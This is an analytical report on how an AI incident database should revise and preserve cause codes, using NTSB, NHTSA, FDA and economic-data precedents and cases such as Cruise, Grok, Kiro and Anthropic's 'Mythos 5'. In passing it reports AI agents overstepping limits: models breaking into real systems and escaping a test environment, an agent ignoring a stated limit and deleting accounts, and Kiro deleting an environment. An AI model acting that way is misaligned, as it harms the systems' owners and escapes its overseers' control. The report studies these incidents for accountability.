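The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. It publishes preliminary reports that contain facts but no finding of cause. Its board members decide on a *probable cause* at the end of the investigation, often more than a year later.

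In March 2018 an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In a preliminary report that May, the NTSB said the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but Uber kept emergency braking disabled whenever the car was under computer control. The safety operator told investigators that they had been monitoring the system's interface. Someone coding the crash then would probably have chosen design fault as the cause.

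In November 2019 the board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because they were distracted by a personal mobile phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak state oversight of testing. The early facts about braking were still true, but a database that replaced "design fault" with "human error" would have lost them. It could have kept both codes by recording main and contributing causes separately.

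The NTSB can change its findings after the final report. A party to the investigation, or another person with a direct interest, can petition the board to reconsider. The petitioner has to present new evidence or show that the findings are erroneous. These grounds correspond to two of the four reasons for changing a code. The board decides, so a manufacturer can argue for a different cause but cannot enter one itself.

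An investigation can also end without finding a cause. After a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, the NTSB could not determine why the plane went out of control. A similar crash near Pittsburgh in 1994 led investigators to a fault that could make the rudder move the wrong way, and in 2001 the board revised its report on the earlier crash to name the rudder as the cause. If the board had guessed at a cause in its 1992 report, later investigators would have had another wrong explanation to disprove.

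The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, handles revisions more simply. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Each report has an identifier and a version number. When a company sends new information, the identifier stays the same and the version number rises. Another field links reports by different companies about the same crash. Some crashes therefore appear in more than one row of the published data, so an analyst counting crashes needs to select one version of each report and then group the reports by crash.

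An incident database could easily adopt version numbers. But a change from version 1 to version 2 might be a corrected street name or a completely different account of a crash, so researchers need a reason code with each version number to know which changes matter.

### A rule for reclassification

An incident database has no investigators of its own and often depends on volunteers, so it needs a rule that is easy to apply. The following one combines the NTSB's grounds for reconsideration with the AIID's division of responsibility:

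1. *Trigger*: Editors review a code when a document brings direct evidence about the cause, when the source behind the code amends its account, when somebody identifies a specific error, or when the codebook, classifier or incident boundary changes. Another article repeating a known finding is not enough.
2. *Decision*: One editor proposes a change and another, who did not assign the existing code, approves it. If they disagree, the editor responsible for the taxonomy decides. The developer can submit evidence but has no vote.
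3. *Replacement*: A new code replaces an old one when the evidence contradicts the claim on which the old code depended and supports the new code better.
4. *Coexistence*: Codes stand side by side when both causes contributed, when credible sources conflict and the evidence favours neither, or when the codes come from different codebooks.
5. *Undetermined*: Editors use this code when the evidence does not make any cause probable, or when a source withdraws its explanation and nothing replaces it. They give the reason and set a date to look again.

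The AI Incident Database has no central authority over its taxonomies, so each taxonomy's editor is well placed to settle disputes about its definitions. Disputes about facts may require technical knowledge, and the editor should be able to ask for help from someone who has it.

Requiring a second editor will delay some good corrections. In the meantime, the database can mark the current code "under review" so that readers don't rely on it too heavily. When a classifier rerun changes hundreds of labels, the second editor could check a random sample plus every change that contradicts a label assigned by a person. If the sample contains many errors, the old labels should stay current until someone fixes the classifier.

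Coexisting codes are also useful when automated coders disagree. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a list of security risks against recorded incidents, three language models independently assigned each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or marked it out of scope. The researchers put incidents on which the models could not agree in a separate low-confidence tier. Such disagreement doesn't mean that an incident had three causes. A person should read those incidents first, and may find that the report is vague or that two categories overlap.

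If one coder calls the library incident misalignment and another calls it malfunction because they use different definitions, the record should keep both codes, each with its codebook version, rather than change to "undetermined." "Undetermined" would be right if the developer announced that it had misread its logs and no longer knew why the agent deleted the accounts, even though the record would then seem less informative than before.

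### Applying the rule to the Mythos 5 incident

The AIID has no cause code for Incident 1628, so the codes below are those the rule would have produced. The codebook stays the same throughout, so no change in the table comes from a change in definitions. Its three relevant codes are "operational failure", "mistake" (for a system that does not realise it will cause harm), and "misalignment" in Anthropic's broader sense.

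The press had a reasonable basis for its first interpretation. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the models seemed focused on their assigned evaluations and not on pursuing independent goals. Anthropic had warned that its July post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the post if details changed, which gave an editor good reason to schedule a review.

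| Date in 2026 | New material | Decision and reason | Codes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic's first account; coverage by Axios and others | None, because the record does not exist yet | None |
| 8 August | AIID editors create Incident 1628 | First coding, from the July account | Operational failure (main, known); mistake (contributing, potential) |
| 31 August | Anthropic's preliminary finding of two alignment issues | Add a code: new evidence that does not yet settle what the model believed | Operational failure (main, known); mistake and misalignment (contributing, potential) |
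| 9 September | Anthropic's full assessment, with experiments | Withdraw "mistake" and give misalignment a larger role: new evidence | Operational failure (main, known); misalignment (main, potential) |
| 10 September | The Next Web blames the evaluation supply chain | No change, because the article interprets the same assessment | As on 9 September |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test | No change, because that was a separate incident; link the two records | As on 9 September |
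| 5 December | No METR findings on this incident so far | Keep the review open | As on 9 September |

The incident was disclosed on 30 July, but a query for 1 August returns nothing because the AIID created the record on 8 August. A query for 20 August returns the July explanation, and one for 20 September returns the explanation that replaced it. The event date remains uncertain throughout, since 30 July is only the disclosure date. If METR established the real date, an editor would add a row without changing the cause codes.

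The code "operational failure" remains after every review because nothing has contradicted Anthropic's finding about the open connection. Axios's observation has also held up. In September, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercises they were given. Under Anthropic's definition, a model that stays on task can still be misaligned if it disregards the harm it may cause along the way.

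Editors could reasonably disagree about whether "misalignment" should still be marked as potential. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so an editor can read how the model dealt with signs that it was on the real internet and could then make a fair case for "known". But the strongest evidence comes from the resampling experiments, which nobody outside Anthropic has reported repeating on this incident. AISI's similar findings make the explanation more plausible, though they concern a different test.

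METR's investigation would trigger another review whatever it concluded. If METR confirmed Anthropic's explanation from the transcripts and its interviews with staff, editors could mark misalignment as known. If it found that the model had sincerely mistaken the internet for a simulation, editors would add "mistake" again as a new row, either beside misalignment or in place of it, depending on how well METR's evidence accounted for the results of the September experiments.

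## How far to trust a developer's account of its own failure

Nearly all the evidence that changed the Mythos 5 codes came from Anthropic, the company responsible for both the model and the test. Editors will often have to rely on the developer like this. Because only the developer has the full logs, an outsider who rejects its explanation usually has no better one. Atherton and McGregor put company disclosures in their top group of sources for starting a record, along with court filings and regulators' notices.

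They rank these documents highly because such documents can directly establish that an event took place. But they also warn that an institution can be "self-protective about responsibility", and this applies to developers, who may lose customers, face a lawsuit or attract a regulator's attention if they blame their own model. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best available methods for analysing causes. A developer's explanation of an incident can therefore be poor even if the developer knows more about it than anyone else.

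A developer's postmortem might leave out a fact that would change the cause code, name the least damaging of several real causes, or be mistaken in good faith. An editor needs a different check for each fault.

### Omission: the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

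Cruise later published a review of its conduct, written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. At those briefings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they never mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of the briefings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

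According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports. It filed the one-day report after giving the regulator the video on 3 October, and the ten-day report on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, ten days after California had suspended its permits for driverless cars.

Someone who coded the crash from the first two reports would have blamed the human driver, which was right for the first collision. But those reports left out the part of the event in which the AI system most clearly failed. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

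Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that Cruise would pay the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) a penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. The CPUC had also ordered the company to answer for misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

In November, Cruise resolved a criminal charge and accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

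Quinn Emanuel had concluded earlier that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because much of the law firm's analysis concerned the oral briefings, the charge concerned a written report, and the agreement was a negotiated settlement rather than a verdict. Still, the review was harsh about Cruise's leadership and much gentler about intent, which carried the greater legal risk. Editors should expect a similar pattern in other reviews that a company pays for.

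Editors also need to word claims from the legal documents carefully. Atherton and McGregor let editors state an admitted event directly, but tell them to keep describing wrongdoing as alleged after a settlement without an admission. An editor could therefore write that Cruise admitted providing a false record. But in the consent order, NHTSA asserts that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the two reports, so an editor relying on that document alone should attribute the claim to the agency.

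Omissions are hard to spot because every sentence in the account may be true. On its form, NHTSA asks companies to describe the events before, during and after a crash. An editor can divide any incident the same way and look for a stage the developer skipped. Any evidence supplied with the account is also worth opening. NHTSA had a video of the dragging for a month before it received a written report that mentioned the dragging.

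### A favourable choice of cause: Grok and Kiro

xAI's statement about Grok's unprompted remarks on an alleged white genocide in May 2025, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process.

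xAI's account may be true, but the same facts support more than one cause. A person inserted an instruction that the company did not want, which suggests misuse by an insider, but the company's controls also let that person change a public chatbot's instructions without effective review, which suggests an operational failure. xAI emphasised that the change was unauthorised, which directed attention towards the unnamed person and away from the controls.

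Engadget also notes that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that discussed misinformation spread by Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved change to the prompt. After two such edits in about three months, weak controls look like the more useful explanation. xAI responded in May by publishing Grok's prompts and promising round-the-clock monitoring. Outsiders could read later changes, but they still couldn't establish who had made the earlier one or why.

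Amazon had a commercial reason to choose its words carefully in February 2026, because it sells agentic tools to customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Financial Times had reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

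Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. The company argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual change.

Amazon's argument shows that the access controls were a cause, but it doesn't rule out Kiro's decision as another. As Gizmodo replied, a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. To rule out Kiro's decision, Amazon would have to show that an engineer with the same permissions would probably have deleted the environment too. Its post did not address the reported deletion.

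A coder could record the misconfigured access as a known contributing cause based only on Amazon's account, and record the agent's decision as a potential cause, citing the Financial Times.

Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial may therefore have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that there was no second event.

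A month later Amazon issued another correction, this time about outages on its retail site. It wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident "was unrelated to AI". In the same post it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This explanation is more useful for assigning a cause code than the phrase "unrelated to AI", and it points to a different cause.

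*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. Whoever deleted it may have been protecting the company's AI tools or correcting a mistake, and an outsider cannot tell which. The Financial Times wasn't entirely reliable either, since according to Amazon it had corrected some of its first claims.

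A practical check is to list every cause that the developer's own facts would support before looking at which one the developer emphasised. In both of Amazon's posts and in xAI's, the facts support more causes than the company named in its summary.

### Honest error

Anthropic's July diagnosis, which relied too heavily on its models' stated beliefs, is the clearest example of an apparently honest mistake. The diagnosis also favoured the company, so we cannot distinguish this fault from the previous one by motive alone. The mistake seems honest because Anthropic published the passages from the models' reasoning that fitted its diagnosis badly, warned that its account might change, and withdrew the mistaken inference within six weeks.

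An explanation can also be wrong because it was given early. In July 2025 Grok began posting Nazi references. Musk said on 9 July that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The Grok team later said, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that a 7 July update to an upstream code path had altered the chatbot's behaviour. The team's explanation puts more of the blame on xAI and less on users than Musk's does, but both could be true, since the update could have made Grok too compliant.

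A mistaken statement becomes an omission if the company learns the truth and doesn't correct it. When Cruise issued its first press statement, employees did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that the company failed to update the statement after they found out, because it was preoccupied with correcting reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. An editor should therefore record both when a company learned a fact and when it published it. A short delay while staff check their findings is normal, but it is not normal for a company to leave a known injury out of its reports for a month.

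### How often medical device makers misfile their reports

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers' postmortems are wrong. Medical device reports offer a rough comparison. US manufacturers generally have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. They file most of the reports in the FDA's public database and classify each event themselves as a death, an injury or a malfunction.

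Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021) studied these classifications in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*. They used software to search the written descriptions in reports from December 1991 to April 2020 for terms suggesting that the patient had died, and checked samples by hand. About 290,000 reports contained such terms, and filers had classified 52% of these as deaths. The researchers estimated that 23% of the rest, or about 31,500 reports, also described a death. If all the death classifications were correct, about one in six reports of deaths was in the wrong category.

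This matters because the FDA reviews every report classified as a death, but not every report in the other categories. The study does not show that the devices caused these deaths or that anyone meant to hide them. Some manufacturers may have chosen "malfunction" because they thought the patient had died of something else. But in each case the report's text mentioned a death that its label left out, much as Cruise's video showed the dragging that its reports omitted. Anyone who imports a company's labels into a database without reading the descriptions will import these errors too.

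Late reports are also common. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date on which the manufacturer learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report:

| Time taken | Share of reports |
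|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports, so the people who maintain an incident database would do better to judge each company by its own record than to distrust them all equally. The missing dates are also a problem, because the manufacturer supplies the date it learned of the event, and without that date nobody can tell whether its report was late.

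These percentages show that a fair number of reports are late or misclassified, even in an industry with a legal duty to report and decades of practice. They don't apply to AI postmortems, which are mostly voluntary and much longer than a form.

### What companies tell their investors

Securities filings are another possible source. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be legally liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings cover harm from AI systems.

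They combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident, and each filing passage that disclosed an AI risk, to one of 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, its agreement score with a human coder was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident directly. They could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents:

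| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The test was lenient. A general warning that AI products may produce inaccurate output would count as disclosing an incident in which a chatbot gave false information, even if the company never mentioned the chatbot. Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

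Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies tend to include a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. To check whether chance could explain why companies disclosed so few social harms in advance, they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29% of social harms in advance, compared with 1% in the real data.

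The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but disclosures usually stay generic after an incident. In the 845 cases where companies had disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident, they left the relevant passage unchanged 45% of the time and made changes that added nothing about the risk another 44% of the time. Only 23 of all 1,901 incidents led a company to revise a passage to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

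Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their securities filings. The study counts only these filings, so a company could publish a long investigation on its own website and still be recorded as not having reported the incident. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the law doesn't require companies to report incidents too small to matter to investors. The figure therefore doesn't show how often developers explain their failures in public, or how honestly they do it.

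For coders, the study mainly shows the limits of what a filing can prove. A filing that does not mention an incident is very weak evidence that nothing happened. Amazon's filings already included the relevant type of risk for only 8 of 150 incidents. A filing that does mention a risk may still describe it as hypothetical after it has occurred. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that they had already caused an incident. Legal liability may make companies careful about what they write, but it does not make them write much about causes.

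### Admissions against interest

A common rule of thumb is to give more weight to a statement that hurts the person making it. Under a version of this rule, US courts can admit some second-hand statements that were so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them true.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the rule to the parts of a statement that incriminate the speaker. Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he told them that he was transporting it for Williamson. He admitted his own part but put more of the blame on Williamson. By the same reasoning, Amazon's admission that it had misconfigured a role deserves extra weight, but its claim in the same sentence that AI was not to blame does not.

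A company's damaging admission is usually stronger evidence than a flattering explanation, because the company is unlikely to make the admission if it is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coder thinks an explanation is as likely to be true as false. If the company would offer a flattering explanation 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the coder's confidence only from 50% to 60%. If the company would make a damaging admission 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the coder's confidence from 50% to about 97%.

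A company can gain by looking candid, which can make its admissions weaker evidence. A frank postmortem may reassure customers and regulators, and an AI company that presents itself as careful about safety has a particular reason to publish one. Investors may also reward openness. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. If such rewards tripled the chance of a false admission in the example, from 1% to 3%, the coder's confidence would be about 91%, so the admission would still be strong evidence.

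A company might also want its model to look powerful. A report that the model broke into a well-defended system is embarrassing, but it also makes the model look skilled. Editors should therefore separate claims about ability from claims about fault. OpenAI might benefit from the news that its models found a way out of a test environment, but it is hard to see how it benefited from disclosing that, two weeks before the break-in, its on-call staff had advised against stopping a suspicious run.

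How far to trust an account also depends on what the company would have had to admit instead. In July, Anthropic admitted an operational failure, which was certainly against its interest compared with saying nothing. But an open internet connection is easier to fix than a flaw in a model that customers are using, so Anthropic admitted the less damaging of the two causes. The same is true of Amazon's misconfigured role and xAI's unauthorised edit. The September disclosure about the training tasks that Anthropic had left out of Mythos 5 is a much better example of a real admission, because there was no obvious alternative explanation that would have been more embarrassing.

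Even then, the rule only makes deliberate falsehood less likely. Anthropic surely knows which tasks it used in training, but it could honestly be wrong about how far leaving some out affected the model's behaviour. Similarly, the library's developer reported that its agent restated the limit and then ignored it, which blamed its own product when it might have blamed the library's permissions. This makes the report more believable, but the developer could still have misread the agent's reasoning.

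### A scale for grading self-reports

The scale below grades each claim in a developer's account by how much of it outsiders can check. A single grade for the whole postmortem would be misleading, because the developer may release full logs to support one claim and give no evidence for another.

| Grade | What supports the claim | Example | What a coder could mark as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | The company's word | Amazon's claim that AI did not cause the Kiro outage | Admissions of specific facts |
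| 2. Detailed account | Dates, methods and a sequence of events that a witness could contradict | Anthropic's July post | Also facts that the company observed directly and had no obvious motive to misreport |
| 3. Released evidence | Logs, transcripts, prompts or test data | Anthropic's transcript of the Mythos 5 incident | Also whatever the released material shows by itself |
| 4. Review on the company's terms | An outsider whom the company hired, or who saw what the company selected | Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise | Also facts that the reviewer confirmed from original records |
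| 5. Independent access | An outsider who chose what to examine and could publish disagreement | The federal investigation of Cruise | Also explanations of why it happened, if the evidence is good enough |

A developer can reach the third grade without publishing everything. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report could include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and settings that would help others reconstruct the event. The developer would keep fuller records for investigators to request. For serious incidents, investigators might also need to work with the model itself, perhaps at the developer's offices.

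The order of the third and fourth grades is debatable. A company chooses which transcripts to release, but anyone can check its reading of them. A hired reviewer may see far more evidence, but the public may get only the reviewer's conclusion. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, which no outsider could have done with released files. When a coder has both kinds of evidence, it is best to use the reviewer's facts and be more cautious about the reviewer's judgement of blame.

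A review is most useful when it assesses the developer's argument as well as the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and wrote that its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A database that recorded only METR's agreement would have omitted these reservations. METR was reviewing a risk report and not an incident, but a coder can expect a review of a postmortem to similarly combine agreement with criticism.

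METR's continuing work on the Anthropic incidents could reach the fifth grade, depending on how freely it can choose its evidence and publish its findings. Few AI incidents will reach that grade. Even official investigations can end early, as when NHTSA closed its inquiry into possible defects in Cruise's cars after the company had recalled its software and ceased operations. So the most detailed public explanation of why the car pulled over is probably still the one Cruise commissioned.

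The grade shows how much of a developer's account readers must take on trust, and a developer can improve its grade by releasing more information. A low grade does not mean that a claim is false. xAI's explanation of the May incident may be completely accurate, and a court could one day confirm it.

### Whether discounting punishes candour

A developer might reasonably object that publishing a detailed account of a failure gives critics more to pick apart than publishing nothing. If databases treat every postmortem with suspicion, lawyers will advise their clients to say as little as possible.

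The scale partly answers this by discounting unsupported claims and giving better grades to companies that show their evidence. Anthropic's September assessment earns more trust than Amazon's short rebuttal, even though the assessment contains far more damaging material. There is some precedent for rewarding openness. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, federal prosecutors gave Cruise credit for conducting a thorough internal investigation and publishing the findings when they agreed to defer its prosecution, though they still fined the company.

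If a developer has not explained an incident, the database's editors should also say so in the record and give the date they last checked. Readers of the library's record could then tell whether the developer had found no fault in its agent or had never reported looking for one.

Comparing companies raises a harder problem. Anthropic widened its search after July, found a fourth incident and published it. A developer that never searched would have a shorter list, and one that published only a bare assertion might never receive a misalignment code. Ranking developers by their number of misalignment codes would therefore penalise those that searched hardest. Publishing the grades next to the counts would help, but journalists and competitors can still quote the counts alone, so a candid company will probably be at some disadvantage whatever the database does.

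## Whether to keep the codes assigned from press reports

The library's record now lists "misalignment" as the cause, but its history still includes "software malfunction". An editor might reasonably ask why the old code should remain, since it was based on little more than a newspaper quotation. A reader could also mistake it for the current one.

### Three premises for keeping them

The argument for preservation has three premises:

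1. Other researchers must be able to reproduce a published study, and for that they need the codes its authors used.
2. Later readers need to see what people knew at each stage, or they will judge earlier decisions unfairly.
3. Nobody can measure how often early coding goes wrong unless the early codes survive.

Since nobody can work out the old codes from the new ones, a database that accepts these premises has to store both.

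Economists have faced the same problem for decades because statistical agencies keep revising their figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs two databases to deal with it. FRED shows the latest version of each series, and ALFRED, launched in 2006, stores the versions that updates replace. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) gives the example of the change in US employment in January 2008. The first estimate, published that February, was a loss of 17,000 jobs, which was revised a month later to a loss of 22,000. The figure first turned positive in February 2011, and by March 2021 it was a gain of 11,000.

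Revisions like this can reverse a study's result. In 1978 the economist Robert Hall tested a theory that households plan their spending over a lifetime. If the theory is right, last quarter's consumption should help predict this quarter's, and earlier quarters should add nothing. Hall's data were consistent with this. Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, repeated the test on the figures available in May 1977 and got nearly the same result. When they used the February 1998 figures for the same years, the earlier quarters did help predict consumption.

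The result had held up through many revisions and failed only after the government changed its method of adjusting for prices. Someone who had only the 1998 figures might have concluded that Hall had made a mistake, but the test was sound and the measurements had changed. The same could easily happen to a study of incident causes after a database adopts a new codebook. Keeping old data can also show that a finding doesn't depend much on which version is used. Croushore and Stark repeated a well-known study of business cycles on three versions of the data, and its general findings barely changed.

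Somebody must keep the old codes for a study to be reproducible, though it doesn't have to be the database. Researchers can save their own copies of the data, and the AIID's public snapshots make that easy. But researchers often don't save copies. Croushore and Stark cite earlier work that failed to replicate many empirical papers in economics. A database can preserve the codes for every study at once.

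### Judging decisions by what people knew

Atherton and McGregor describe hindsight bias as treating a later recall, verdict or disclosure as evidence that the risk was obvious when the incident happened. Suppose a regulator read Anthropic's July account of its test intrusions and responded in August by requiring developers to isolate their test environments. If a database kept only the September diagnosis, a later reader might think the regulator had ignored a known problem with the models. Also keeping the August code would show that the regulator acted on the explanation available at the time.

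A famous example from economics is the Federal Reserve's monetary policy in the 1970s, which was too loose and was followed by high inflation. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008) describes research by Athanasios Orphanides, who found that the Fed had overreacted to poor estimates of how far the economy was running below its potential. With accurate estimates, it would have loosened policy much less. Anyone who judged the Fed using today's estimates would miss this explanation.

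Hindsight can also make a warning system look better than it was. Croushore cites a study of the US index of leading economic indicators, which seems to predict past recessions well but had a very poor record at the time. The difference arose partly because its makers changed the method after it had failed. A researcher testing whether some early sign would have identified misaligned agents should therefore use the information available at the time, including the codes assigned from press reports.

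A code assigned from press reports records what an outsider concluded, not what the developer knew. Readers therefore need the developer's timeline to judge the developer's decisions. For example, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a code based on Hugging Face's first disclosure would not excuse them.

### Measuring the errors in early coding

Croushore distinguishes two kinds of revision. If a first estimate makes the best possible use of the available information, later revisions add *news*, and nobody can predict their direction. If the first estimate is the truth plus a measurement error, revisions reduce *noise*, and past revisions can help predict future ones. When revisions to US industrial production proved predictable, the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the figures, and the predictability disappeared.

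An incident database could run a similar check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers investigate 100 incidents coded from press reports as "malfunction" and 50 coded as "misalignment". They find that 30 of the malfunctions were misalignment and one of the misalignment cases was a malfunction. Coders would learn that press coverage leads them towards "malfunction", and could treat that code more cautiously. If editors had overwritten the old codes, the database would show 71 malfunctions and 79 cases of misalignment, with no sign that most of the errors ran in one direction.

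Revisions to US employment figures are an imperfect precedent because they cover every month, while developers choose which incidents to investigate in public. According to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*, statisticians regularly revise the employment figures, first as more employers respond and then to align them with state administrative records. An incident database gets better codes only for the incidents that developers investigate publicly, so an error rate calculated from those incidents may not apply to the rest.

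### The case for deleting them

A cause code, unlike an employment figure, can imply that a particular person did something wrong. Suppose the newspaper had reported that the library's IT officer ordered the deletion out of spite, the coder had entered "misuse", and the postmortem then showed that the report about the officer was false. If the old code stays in a public history, next to an article that names the officer, a future employer could find the accusation and never read the correction.

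Companies can make a similar complaint. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, notes that US product liability law increasingly applies to software. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were pending. A developer facing such a lawsuit would not want the other side to quote a "misalignment" code that the database had since dropped. But old codes can also favour a company. In Anthropic's case the earlier diagnosis was milder, so deleting it would remove a label the company might prefer to the current one.

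Outdated codes can also spread by accident. Researchers combine databases, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with three, and the combined file does not change when an editor corrects one of the original databases. The more old codes a database publishes, the more likely someone is to copy the wrong one.

Several codes on one record can confuse people even if each is properly labelled. A coder may know that a developer's logs are better evidence than a spokesperson's remark, but a casual reader who sees "malfunction", "misuse" and "misalignment" in a row may conclude that nobody knows the cause, or choose the code that suits an argument.

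The AIID guide's argument for consistency supports standard names for cause codes, but not the disposal of earlier findings. Atherton and McGregor write that "Ontological consistency matters more than preserving every historical label." The sentence concerns the shared vocabulary for people, organisations and systems, where two labels often mean nearly the same thing. For instance, the guide prefers "Transit systems" to "Public transit systems" when ownership is mixed or irrelevant. Merging those two labels loses little, whereas replacing "malfunction" with "misalignment" changes the database's claim about an event.

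The case for deleting a code is strongest when editors remove the whole record because the evidence no longer supports AI involvement. If a supposedly AI-generated video proves to be genuine, the code describes an AI failure that did not happen. But a researcher who counted the record in June still needs to know why it was missing in December. A short page with the incident number, the dates and the reason for removal would explain this without repeating the false claim.

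### How journals treat retracted papers

Scientific journals also have to decide what to do with published claims that nobody should rely on, and they usually leave a retracted paper online and mark it. The *Retraction Guidelines* of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) ask journals to publish a free-to-read notice that links to the paper and states who is retracting it and why. In 2024 the US standards body NISO added detailed advice on labelling. According to a summary in Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, publishers should put "RETRACTED:" before the title and a prominent watermark on the text.

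Removing the text altogether is rare. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) reserves removal for cases such as a court order, a risk to someone's privacy, a threat to public health or a violation of a third party's legal rights. The publisher still keeps the paper's metadata, such as its title and authors, so readers can see that it existed.

Marking works less well than one might hope. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, reports that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. This is probably the best evidence for the worry about stale labels, but it doesn't show that deletion would work better. The figure leaves out researchers who saw the mark and decided not to cite the paper, and deleting a paper from a journal's website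 would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

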